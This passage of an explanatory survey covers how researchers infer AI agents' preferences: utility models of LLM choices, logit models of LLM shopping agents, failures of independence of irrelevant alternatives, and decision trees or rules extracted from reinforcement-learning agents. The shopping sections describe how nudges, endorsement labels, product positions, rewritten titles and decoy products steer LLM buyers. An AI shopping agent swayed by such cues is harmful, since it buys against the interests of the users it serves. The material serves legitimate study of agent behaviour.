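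Murthy and colleagues also tracked how the utility weights changed during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of feedback with two training methods, making eight combinations. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama throughout, whichever feedback it received, so the starting model seems to have mattered more than the feedback.

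This is more encouraging than the writing experiment, although the tests are quite different. The polite-speech weights responded to instructions that told the LLM directly what to value. Zhou and Ackerman's LLMs also responded to direct instructions, but did not respond to an outcome they ranked highly on their own. The response to instructed goals shows that the speech model measures something real, but not that its default weights are stable values.

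The evidence that the utility model fits is modest. On held-out data, the mean squared error was 0.03 with the fitted parameters and 0.06 with random ones. Almost any sensible model should beat random parameters, so a version without the third utility would have been a more useful comparison. In one of the three versions of the scenario, the LLM also had to predict what a speaker would most likely say, so its answer may reflect its expectations about people more than its own priorities.

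### Goals and errors

All these models assume that the agent tends to choose what it values more, and they treat the remaining choices as noise. Researchers can't infer that assumption from the choices themselves, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents its goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into actions. Together, these produce the policy that researchers observe, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces exactly that policy from that reward.

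The shopping agent that picked the better-rated product in 80 of 100 pairs provides a simple case:

| Value of a better rating | How the agent turns values into choices | Better-rated picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | favours higher values (β = 1.39) | 80% |
| −1 | mistakenly favours lower values (β = −1.39) | 80% |
| 0 | has no goal and follows a fixed habit | 80% |

The agent in the second row dislikes good ratings but consistently chooses against its own preferences. All three agents can behave identically in every environment, so no amount of new data can separate them. This is a more serious problem than the overlap between rating and price in the first shop, which a new environment could resolve.

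Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity is not enough to justify choosing the explanation in the first row. Reversing both the goals and the planner adds only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed explanation is almost as simple as the original. An explanation with no goals, in which the planner contains the agent's policy, can be simpler than the true one because it doesn't need to describe goals and mistakes separately.

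Researchers therefore have to make assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Thurstone's model assumes that the agent always picks the higher draw and that its errors are equally likely to favour either outcome. With those assumptions and enough varied pairs, the choices determine the utilities, apart from the zero point and the unit of measurement. Zhou and Ackerman showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which also assumes that a leaning towards the first option is an error and not something the LLM values. These assumptions are reasonable, but the same data could not refute a researcher who rejected them.

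In the dictator game, Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly by noting that offers of around 40% to 50% are commonly accepted. That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, where Player A gets nothing if the offer is refused, but not in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. If the explanation is accurate, the generous offer came at least partly from confusing the two games, and the fitted α misrepresents that mistake as a dislike of inequality.

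Researchers could restate the rule about refusals more plainly and see whether Phi 4 still shares the money. Their interpretation would assume that a clearer explanation removes mistakes without changing goals. If Phi 4 shares because it misreads the rules, a later model that reads them correctly would keep the money, but if it shares because it has a goal of fairness, a more careful later model would still split it.

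## Choice models of AI shopping agents

The utilities that researchers estimate for outcomes such as tax credits have no natural unit. In a shop every option has a price, so researchers can express the effect of any other feature as the price change that would offset it. They usually do this with the conditional logit, which applies the softmax rule to a weighted sum of each option's attributes.

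### Reading a coefficient as a price

On a page with several products, a simple version of U_j, the utility of product j, is

U_j = b_row × (1 if j is in the top row, otherwise 0) + b_price × ln(price) + b_rating × rating + θ_j

Each b is a coefficient to estimate. The constant θ_j covers everything about the product that stays fixed, such as its brand and picture. The model has no separate inverse temperature, because raising it would have the same effect as multiplying every term by the same number. An LLM with larger coefficients may therefore respond more strongly to every attribute or choose more consistently. Ratios of coefficients from the same LLM avoid this problem.

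Moving to the top row adds b_row to a product's utility, and multiplying its price by λ adds b_price × ln λ. The two cancel when

λ = exp(−b_row / b_price)

If b_row is 1.224 and b_price is −1.623, λ is 2.13. A product in the top row could then cost 113% more than in the bottom row and still sell equally well. A product in the bottom row would need a 53% price cut to make up for its position.

### A shop with random pages

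Those two coefficients are estimates for Claude Sonnet 4. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES. The figures here come from the paper's October 2025 version. Each page of the shop shows eight Amazon listings in two rows of four, and the products span eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The LLM receives a screenshot and a prompt to buy whatever would suit a typical person.

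The researchers generated 500 pages per category. On each page they shuffled the products, changed the ratings and review counts, and multiplied each price by a random factor, usually between 0.74 and 1.35. They also randomly assigned labels, including "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", which is an endorsement by the shop. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning. Newer versions have since replaced all three.

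| Coefficient | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row (against bottom row) | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| First column (against fourth) | −0.297 | 1.122 | −0.264 |
| Second column | 0.557 | 0.019 | −0.742 |
| Third column | 0.416 | −0.013 | 0.162 |
| "Sponsored" | −0.135 | −0.248 | −0.263 |
| "Overall Pick" | 1.060 | 0.802 | 1.897 |
| ln(price) | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
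| Rating, per star | 4.913 | 8.300 | 5.388 |
| ln(number of reviews) | 0.415 | 0.739 | 0.501 |

All three LLMs favour the top row, but they differ in which columns they favour. If the eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the one in the top left corner 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it only 11% of the time and the product to its right 27% of the time.

Some of the effects are equivalent to large price changes. The "Overall Pick" label offsets a price increase of 92% for Claude Sonnet 4, 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An extra 0.1 stars offsets increases of 35%, 67% and 28%, respectively. The largest figures call for caution. The random factor more than doubled a product's price only about 1% of the time, so these figures depend on the assumption that utility keeps falling at the same rate with the logarithm of price.

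### Why the pages are random

Real purchase records would not support the same conclusions. Shops tend to endorse products that already sell well and put them at the top, so sales figures mix the effect of position with the effect of whatever made the product popular. Rating and price overlapped similarly in the 100 shopping choices discussed earlier. Shuffling the products randomly removes the overlap between position and quality.

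The records could be very misleading about the effect of the "Sponsored" label, because sellers buy advertisements partly to get a better position. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label lowers utility by 0.135, which alone would reduce a product's share from 10% to 8.9%. But being in the top row instead of the bottom row raises utility by 1.224, so an advertisement that moved the product from the bottom to the top would increase its share from 10% to about 25%, even with the label. An analyst who compared sponsored and unsponsored products without accounting for position would wrongly conclude that the label attracts AI agents.

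Randomisation identifies the average effect of a change on pages like these. It does not guarantee that the logit formula is right.

### A tenth of a star

Allouah and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment that can check the formula, although they did not use it that way. They showed the same LLMs eight products that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher or a price 1% lower. The predictions below, which are not in the paper, come from the coefficients above, averaged over the eight positions.

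| Share choosing the better product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 stars higher, predicted | 18% | 23% | 19% |
| 0.1 stars higher, observed | 71% | 85% | 100% |
| 1% cheaper, predicted | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 1% cheaper, observed | 99.5% | 91% | 99% |

The logit does very badly here, probably because the products on the original pages differed in many ways, and an LLM's judgment of those differences could vary from page to page. The logit treats that variation as noise and assumes the same amount of it on every page. When the products are otherwise identical, the LLM has little else to judge, so a tiny advantage usually decides the choice. The price coefficient of −1.6 therefore describes how much price matters relative to everything else on a varied page, and it is weak evidence of whether the LLM notices a discount.

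### Seventeen LLMs and thirty people

A larger study, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), found that the effect of price also depends on whether ratings are equal. The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 LLMs. In each trial, the agent read two product pages as text, each open in its own browser tab, and put one product in the cart. In some trials, one page also carried a nudge, a sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" The researchers first used 50 pairs of products with unmatched ratings, then used pairs with equal ratings, and finally made the prices equal too.

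The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen. Ratings were matched only in the fourth column.

| Agent | Better rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Viewed first | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 16.7 | 13.4 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | −2.0 | 31.2 |
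| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | −9.2 | 37.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 88.8 | 0.5 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | – | 4.0 | 9.9 |

GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought the product it saw first. Averaged over both presentation orders, its choices would split evenly between any two products and look like indifference.

For GPT-5, the average effect of a nudge rose from 13.4 to 53.3 points when ratings and prices were equal. The most effective sentence overall was a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came second, but it offers a real discount, so responding to it is hardly a sign of manipulation.

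The human figures come from 30 people who made 50 choices each, and only the nudge had a statistically significant effect. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are far more sensitive to these features than people are. The average human effect is smaller, but opposite tastes can cancel out in an average, as with the pooled lottery choices. One LLM with one prompt has no such mixture of tastes. Estimating the effects separately for each person would show how much of the gap comes from this cancelling, though 50 choices per person would give only rough estimates.

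### Price matters less when ratings differ

Being cheaper raised a product's chance of being chosen by o3 by 15.2 percentage points when ratings were unmatched and by 83.3 points when they were equal. The price effect was larger with equal ratings for 15 of the 17 LLMs, although the change was tiny for GPT-4.1 Nano. Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents follow a hierarchical rule, in which they compare ratings first and use price when ratings don't decide the choice. When the researchers also equalised prices, the originally cheaper products lost their advantage, so the agents were responding to price itself, not to something else about those products.

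A model that adds percentage points would apply o3's 15.2 points to products with equal ratings and be wrong by 68 points. The logit partly corrects this by adding log-odds. If a good rating already gives a product a 90% chance of being chosen, a low price can add at most ten points.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that this is not enough. It assumes that the better-rated product was also cheaper in half of the unmatched pairs. The two effects for o3 then imply that it chose the better-rated product 96% of the time when that product was cheaper and 81% of the time when it was more expensive. In log-odds, the rating contributes 2.4 and the price 0.9. When the ratings are equal, only the price contributes, so o3 should choose the cheaper product 71% of the time. The observed effect implies that it did so about 92% of the time, which requires a price contribution of 2.4.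 A logit could fit both results only with an interaction term that lets the weight on price depend on whether the ratings differ.

The two sets of pairs contained different products, and the selection rules allowed products with equal ratings to be further apart in price order. Larger price gaps may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because in a separate test price had only a modest effect even when one product cost twice as much as the other.

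Similar caution applies when researchers measure a price-equivalent directly. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave LLMs two matched products, added a selling point to one and raised that product's price until the LLM chose it half the time. At equal prices, LLMs chose the product with the selling point at least 95% of the time for each of six kinds of selling point, but the price increases needed to cancel these effects ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Choice rates alone would not have shown these differences, much as a boundary estimate does not show the true value of β.

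Even the top of that range is far below the 65% to 138% that the logit gives for "Overall Pick". The figures are not directly comparable because the LLMs and the selling points were different. In Buecheler and colleagues' study, price was also almost the only thing that could outweigh the selling point, and the results above suggest that price has much more influence in that situation.

### Adding a duplicate

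Suppose an agent choosing between products A and B picks each half the time. The shop then lists A a second time under a slightly different title.

| | A | Duplicate of A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | – | 50% |
| After, according to the logit | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After, if the agent treats the duplicates as one product | 25% | 25% | 50% |

All three listings have the same utility, so the logit model gives each a one-third chance of being chosen. In general, the ratio P(A)/P(B) equals exp(U_A − U_B), which doesn't depend on what else is on the page. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If it held for duplicates, a seller could raise A's share from 50% to 90% by listing it nine times, but an agent that recognised the duplicates would still buy B half the time.

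Nobody appears to have published a duplicate-product test on AI shopping agents. The closest test is in text classification. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every option on a list. They gave Jev short requests, such as questions to a bank, and a list of possible topics. For requests where two topics were in contention, Jev gave the correct one an average probability of 65.6%. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong topic lowered that average to 64.0%, whereas the logit predicts a fall to about 49%.

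Jev did not treat the two wordings as fully equivalent either. Together they got 36.0%, but the paraphrase got only 12.4 points of that, where an equal split would have given it 18. Rajput and colleagues also found that an unrelated option with almost no probability could shift the odds between the other two by more than random variation would explain.

Whether IIA holds may depend on how a system reads the options. A small model that scored each option separately came close to the logit's prediction. When the researchers added an option, a version of Qwen3.5-4B that read all the options in one prompt violated IIA more strongly than Jev did. A shopping agent usually reads the whole page at once, so the logit's prediction about duplicates may not hold for it.

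IIA can also fail in the opposite direction. In the logit, a new option always takes some share from every existing one. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more likely to choose a job candidate when someone clearly worse than that candidate was added. No choice of coefficients in the logit can reproduce this. A shop could exploit the same weakness by placing a worse, more expensive version beside the product it wants to sell.

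The logit may still predict choices well for ordinary selections of products. El Housni and Ibn Brahim (2026), in *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets*, asked GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to rank their top five from lists of ten products. They fitted the Plackett–Luce model, which applies the logit to first place, then to second place among the remaining products, and so on. On new combinations of products, the product with the highest fitted utility was the LLM's first choice 78.8% of the time. The average log-likelihood of a full top-five ranking was −3.3, compared with −10.3 for random guessing (calculated here from the number of possible rankings). However, the new lists drew on the same 22 to 25 products per category, and random selection would rarely produce the duplicates or decoys that cause problems for the logit.

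### New pages, prompts and versions

The coefficients from a randomised shop are most useful for predicting the average response to the kinds of change the researchers made. A platform could use them to estimate the effect of moving a product to the top row or raising a price by 10%, as long as the page layout, the prompt and the LLM stay the same. The coefficients can't predict the effect of a new product title, because the title is part of θ_j. When Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one mousepad, the mousepad's share among GPT-4.1 buyers rose by 21.8 percentage points.

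Replacing the web page with a text list changed the size of the effects but mostly not their direction. With GPT-4.1, "Overall Pick" raised a 10% share to 56% in the text list, compared with 20% on the web page. More consistent choices could explain part of this increase, since the coefficients for price and rating grew too. But the price-equivalent, which consistency doesn't affect, also rose, from 65% to about 178%.

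Adding to the prompt that the user was price-sensitive had an even larger effect. It changed GPT-4.1's price coefficient from −1.6 to −9.2 and almost eliminated the effect of "Overall Pick". Cherep and colleagues also found that descriptions of the user caused large shifts in choices rather than fine adjustments. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore position, however, barely reduced its preference for the top row, from 1.08 to 0.98.

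Other researchers already reuse these estimates in new settings. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), a simulation study, cites ACES for a utility bonus of 0.90 for products in the first three rows, although the ACES page had only two rows. Another bonus for early positions brings the total to 1.30, while price and quality together change utility by only about 0.15. In ACES, a 35% price increase alone lowers utility by about 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. A position coefficient is meaningful only relative to the price coefficient from the same fit, so combining it with different price weights creates a trade-off that nobody measured.

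Changes to the LLM itself are harder to anticipate. While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly preferred the bottom row (−0.07), while the release clearly preferred the top one (0.59). A different office lamp and a different toilet paper became the best sellers, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) ask what happens to a market when many agents update at the same time, since human customers rarely all change their habits at once.

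Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers or independent evaluators publish a profile of these coefficients for different models and releases. That would help, but their data show that it might not be enough, because the coefficients can change while the model's name stays the same. Between August and September 2025, the estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed, but the top-row coefficient for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.34 to 0.66. In price terms, the value of the top row rose from 17% to about 40%, so a seller relying on the August figure would have badly underestimated it by the end of September.

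## Decision trees and rules extracted from reinforcement-learning agents

In the mock shops, an agent's purchase on one page had no effect on the next page. An agent that drives a car or balances a pole makes hundreds of choices in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Such agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more reward. Researchers often describe what the network has learned by fitting a decision tree or a set of logical rules to its choices, a method called policy extraction. They can normally run the agent on their own computers as often as they like, so they can check what it would do in any situation.

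### From recorded actions to a tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation that ends in an action. In cart-pole, a standard test problem, a cart has to keep a pole upright by moving left or right. The first question in a simple tree might be whether the pole is leaning right. If it is, the next question is whether the pole is already swinging back quickly, and the action is to push the cart left if so and right if not. If the pole is leaning left, a matching question follows, with the pushes reversed. This tree has three questions, or internal nodes, and a depth of 2, because each path to an action passes through two of them.

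Extraction takes three steps:

1. The researcher runs the trained agent many times and records each situation together with the action the agent took.
2. An algorithm fits a tree to the record. The usual one, CART, tries every variable and every cutoff and keeps the question that best separates the actions. Suppose the agent pushed right in 45 of the 50 situations where the pole leaned right, and left in 45 of the 50 where it leaned left. The question about leaning then matches 90% of the actions by itself. The algorithm repeats the search within each half until it reaches a depth limit.
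3. The researcher measures fidelity, the share of held-out situations in which the tree picks the same action as the agent.

Even a very small tree can perform well. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) extracted trees from a cart-pole network with 38,531 parameters, and a tree with only three questions earned the maximum score.

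A tree's measured fidelity depends on which situations the researcher includes. For cart-pole, Dahlin and colleagues used an evenly spaced grid of situations, many of which a competent agent would rarely reach. For a car-racing game, they used frames from the agent's own runs, and trees of depth 16 or more matched the agent almost perfectly on each individual track. But every run on a track began from the same point, so the test frames were probably close copies of frames in the training data, which makes the near-perfect match much less impressive.

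### How small errors grow

The agent's own runs are a biased sample of situations. A good cart-pole agent keeps the pole nearly upright, so its runs give the tree few examples of how to respond to a badly tilted pole. Such tilts will occur when the tree controls the cart, because each of its small errors tilts the pole a little further than the agent would have allowed.

Suppose a tree differs from the agent on 2% of steps, independently. The probability that it matches the agent throughout a 100-step run is 0.98^100, or about 13%. This figure doesn't include compounding, because until its first mismatch the tree is in situations the agent would have visited. After that, the mismatch rate may no longer be 2%.

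Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how an imitator's errors can compound. If it errs with probability ε in the situations the original agent visits, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε instead of Tε. For a task in which each prediction becomes the input for the next, a formula they quote gives about 38 mistakes over 100 steps when ε is 2%, compared with two if errors didn't compound. This is close to a worst case, since in many environments an agent can recover from a mistake within a few steps.

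### Letting the tree act

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The first tree is fitted to the agent's own runs, as before. The tree then takes control, and the researcher records each situation it reaches and the action the agent would have taken there. The researcher adds these records to the earlier ones, fits a new tree to the combined data, and repeats the process, finally keeping the tree that performed best in validation. A log of past behaviour is not enough for this method, because the researcher must be able to obtain the agent's choice of action in new situations.

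DAgger comes with a guarantee. After enough rounds, at least one of the imitators satisfies

total cost of imitator ≤ total cost of agent + u × T × ε + a constant

Here ε is the average error of the best single imitator over all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the agent takes over afterwards. With ε at 2% and 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 2u plus the constant. The bound no longer grows with T² if u is small, which is the case when the agent can recover quickly from any mistake, but if one wrong action can ruin the whole run, u is about as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

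In 2018 a method called VIPER addressed such costly mistakes. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, noted that many trained agents provide more than an action. They also provide Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and then carrying on as usual. VIPER gives each situation the weight

weight(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

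where V(s) is the value of the agent's own choice. When the pole is nearly upright, the agent's push might be worth 100 and the opposite push 99, for a weight of 1. When the pole is about to fall, the values might be 100 and 20, for a weight of 80. VIPER then draws the second situation 80 times as often when it assembles the training data, so the tree spends its questions where an error is expensive.

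Bastani and colleagues prove that an imitator trained with the general method behind VIPER falls short of the original agent's total reward by at most T × ε plus a small term, where ε is now the weighted error. The factor u drops out because the weights already reflect how much reward each mistake loses. The imitator can therefore make many harmless errors as long as it is accurate in the critical situations.

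Neither proof covers ordinary decision trees, because both assume a convex loss function and trees don't have one. Convexity here roughly means that the fitting problem has no misleading local optima. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that VIPER's tree-fitting step is a heuristic. The guarantees are also weak if no tree of the permitted size can imitate the agent, since ε then stays large regardless of the number of rounds. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) makes this criticism of VIPER and trains agents so that their policies are trees from the start.

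VIPER worked well on small problems. Its trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth of the size of DAgger's, and played the video game Pong perfectly from a list of positions and speeds instead of the screen image. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reported that the trees still fell short of the best possible trade-off between size and performance. The main purpose of VIPER was verification, since software can check every branch of a tree, which is rarely feasible for a large network. For a toy version of Pong, the check found a case in which the tree would lose, and lengthening the paddle slightly fixed the problem.

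### Good control with different actions

A proof about the extracted tree applies to the deployed system only if the tree replaces the network. If people keep running the network and use the tree to explain it, the tree's fidelity to the network matters more than the reward the tree earns, and a method that prioritises one may do worse on the other.

Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme example in which one imitator differs from the agent in only a handful of steps but gets no reward, while another differs in a large share of steps and gets almost as much reward as the agent. VIPER's measure ranks the second higher, which is right for someone who wants a good controller but wrong for someone who wants to predict the agent's next action.

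In a master's seminar project, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) fitted a decision tree of depth 7 to the recorded behaviour of an agent that balanced a pole by applying any force between −3 and 3. The agent held the pole almost still with smooth adjustments. They added random noise to its actions while recording so that the data would include recoveries from near-falls. The tree balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs, but it rapidly switched the force back and forth, which rocked the pole from side to side.

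A tree of depth 7 has at most 128 leaves, so it can apply at most 128 different forces, and some jerkiness is unavoidable. The reward was one point for every step the pole stayed up, so it didn't distinguish smooth control from jerky control. On real hardware, such switching causes wear, as with the on-off controller that Cherep and colleagues cite. The project's numbers need some caution, because it reports that the pole swung to about 0.5 radians on each side although a run was supposed to end at 0.209, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

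A tree can also outperform the agent it imitates. In a task where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, some of Dahlin and colleagues' trees scored slightly better than the network they imitated. A tree that reliably scores better than its agent evidently behaves differently from it.

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is a general fault of methods like VIPER, which optimise for reward although their stated purpose is to explain the agent. They report that VIPER's explanations were consistent with the agent's behaviour only about 40% of the time on one combat task in the strategy game StarCraft II. Their alternative subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the extracted policy and the agent assign different probabilities to an action.

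The criticism is fair but slightly overstated. A tree that copied the agent perfectly would also have zero error by VIPER's measure, so copying the agent and minimising that error conflict only when the tree is too small to match the agent everywhere. This conflict matters in practice because people can read only small trees.

### Is a tree with 1,800 questions readable?

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (June 2026), Farooq and Iqbal extracted decision trees from teams of simulated drones. The drones move on a 20 × 20 grid, exchange short coded messages and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. For each drone in a team of five, the researchers fitted a tree to 100,000 recorded decisions and measured its fidelity on another 20,000.

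| Maximum depth | Fidelity | Internal nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | – |
| 12 | 95.4% | – |
| 15 | 97.9% | about 1,800 |
| 20 | 98.3% | about 4,200 |

The last 0.4 percentage points cost about 2,400 extra questions per tree.

Fidelity also depended on the tree's input features. A tree of depth 15 reached only 78.2% with the 14 numbers in a drone's raw observation. The researchers designed 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of different messages received, which raised fidelity to 97.9%. Part of the original shortfall is unsurprising, because the drone's network also uses the messages, which the raw observation leaves out.

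A tree with 97.9% fidelity would match its drone through a full 200-step run only about 1.4% of the time if its errors were independent. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case bound on how much a safety figure for the trees could understate the risk for the networks. The bound adds 200 × 0.021, or 4.2, to the probability of a collision. They acknowledge that this makes it uninformative, because no probability can exceed 1.

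They therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes. The analysis of the trees had put the chance of a collision at 0.3%, and the networks collided in 0.2% of episodes. The match was worse for the chance of capturing all three targets, which was 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks. The location of the errors explains the difference. Only 7% of the disagreements between tree and network occurred with another drone within two cells, while 68% occurred in crowded areas where many messages were arriving. With the same overall fidelity of 97.9%, the collision rate could have been much worse if more of the errors had occurred close to other drones.

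This is good evidence that the collision figure carries over, but simulating the networks had already produced that figure without any tree. The trees are more useful for finding which circumstances lead to a collision, if a person can read them.

A tree with 1,800 internal nodes has about 1,800 leaves, each a separate rule with up to 15 conditions. A person can check any single decision by testing at most 15 conditions, but can't keep all the rules in mind and say how the drone behaves in general. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly calls VIPER's deeper trees explainable, because the rules behind any action can be listed, but not interpretable, because people can't do the trees' computations themselves.

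Farooq and Iqbal say the full trees are for software to verify. For human auditors, they suggest extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone endings. They also count which features appear most often, and distance to the nearest target accounts for 18% of the questions. These counts are a rough guide at best, since one question near the top of a tree affects far more decisions than dozens near the bottom.

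Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, extract a tree with DAgger. Rather than interpreting the whole tree, they take only the path of questions that applies to the current situation and have an LLM turn it into a sentence or two. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, for example, if all the questions on the path are about unexplored rooms, this suggests that the robot is exploring and ignoring the rubble it can see.

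Giving GPT-4 the path through the decision tree had mixed effects on how well it predicted the robot's next action. For a robot that prioritised exploration and was pursuing a long-term goal, GPT-4 was right 95% of the time when given the path and 60% when given a sample of past situations and actions. For a robot that prioritised rescue and was pursuing a short-term goal, it was right 40% of the time with the path and 75% with the sample. Each figure is based on only 20 cases. A path is also only as trustworthy as the tree's match to the robot's behaviour in that situation.

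### Rules from one warehouse in another

Logical rules can be shorter than trees because they don't have to cover every situation. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) extracted such rules from two robots that share a simulated warehouse in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*. The robots earn a reward for carrying requested shelves to a goal, and each sees only the cells within three steps of itself. They can move forward, turn left or right, and load or unload a shelf.

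The researchers recorded the trained robots' actions and described each situation by what the robot was carrying and the direction and distance of any requested shelf, goal or other robot in view. A program searched for the shortest set of rules that fits these examples. One rule it found was to move forward if the robot is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is no more than one cell to the north.

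Short rules can still be misread. According to the paper, one of the loading rules applies when the robot is one cell below a requested shelf. But taken literally, the rule requires a distance of zero, which would put the robot in the shelf's cell.

The main measure, the activation rate, is how often the rules called for a given action when the robot took it. Unlike fidelity, it doesn't count the times the rules called for an action that the robot did not take, so the rule "always move forward" would have an activation rate of 100% for moving forward. The measure doesn't discourage such a rule, though the search for rules does, because each example lists the actions the robot did not take.

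During training, the overall activation rate rose from about 8% to almost 30%. The paper defines this rate as the sum of the rates for each action, so it may not be a share of all steps. Either way, the rules account for at most about 30% of what the robots did, far below the fidelity of the drone trees.

Most of the increase came from loading, while the rates for movement hardly changed. Veronese and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a robot's movements follow no single pattern, since it can replace a right turn with three left turns, but it has no alternative to loading a shelf.

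Three other measures compare the rules themselves. Feature coverage is the share of conditions that mention a given fact. In the rules for loading, the conditions mentioned the position of requested shelves especially often. Syntactic distance measures how much two sets of rules differ in their conditions, and semantic distance measures how much they differ in the actions they prescribe. As training went on, the two robots' rules increasingly prescribed the same actions, except for right turns. Their conditions did not become more alike, so here, as with the rock-paper-scissors programs, different rules can describe much the same behaviour.

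The researchers then took the rules from the smallest and easiest warehouse and checked them against robots' actions in three others:

| Warehouse | Grid | Shelves | Requested at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (source of the rules) | 11 × 10 | 32 | 2 |
| Small, hard | 11 × 10 | 32 | 1 |
| Large | 20 × 10 | 80 | 2 |
| Large, hard | 20 × 10 | 80 | 1 |

The activation rate generally fell for each action, most of all in the large warehouses, but for loading it stayed fairly high everywhere. Veronese and colleagues conclude that the loading rules are the best candidates for reuse in harder settings. They did not let the rules control a robot, so the test shows that the rules still describe some of the behaviour in a larger warehouse, but not whether a robot following them would deliver any shelves. The paper doesn't make clear whether the robots in the other warehouses had trained there or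 in the small one. If they had trained there, the loading rules describe behaviour that separately trained robots share, rather than the behaviour of one pair of robots in new surroundings.

In the second domain, two defenders try to keep an opponent away from a target landmark, and the opponent doesn't know which of two landmarks is the target. The researchers extracted rules from games with the landmarks placed at random in a square, then tested the rules in squares half as wide and twice as wide. Activation rates changed less than in the warehouses. One likely reason is that a wider square changes only the distances, while a larger warehouse also adds shelves.

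## How simple models perform outside the data they were fitted to

Veronese and colleagues tested their warehouse rules on robots in other warehouses. Researchers tested most earlier models, if at all, on the easier task of predicting more choices from the environment that supplied the original data. A good score on that task doesn't show how well a model will predict choices with new prices, a reworded prompt or a different opponent. Economists have a way to measure how well a model predicts under new conditions, which they developed for models of people.

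### Transfer error

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, call a body of data gathered under one set of conditions a domain. To find a model's transfer error, a researcher fits it in one domain, freezes its parameters and measures its average error in another. Some domains are harder to predict than others, so the paper also defines two ratios:

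normalised transfer error = transfer error / lowest error of any compared model when fitted to the new domain

transfer deterioration = transfer error / error of the same model when fitted to the new domain

Suppose a model fitted to one shop misses the choice rates in a second shop by 12 percentage points on average. Refitting it to the second shop lowers the error to 8 points, and the best rival model has an error of 6 points there. The normalised transfer error is then 12/6 = 2, and the deterioration is 12/8 = 1.5. High deterioration means it is worth collecting data in the new shop. Low deterioration does not always mean the model predicts well, because a model that is equally wrong everywhere also has low deterioration.

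A single pair of domains may be unusually easy or hard. With n domains, a researcher can form n(n − 1) ordered pairs, fit the model in the first domain of each pair, test it in the second, and pool the errors. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the pooled errors give an interval for the model's error in a new domain.

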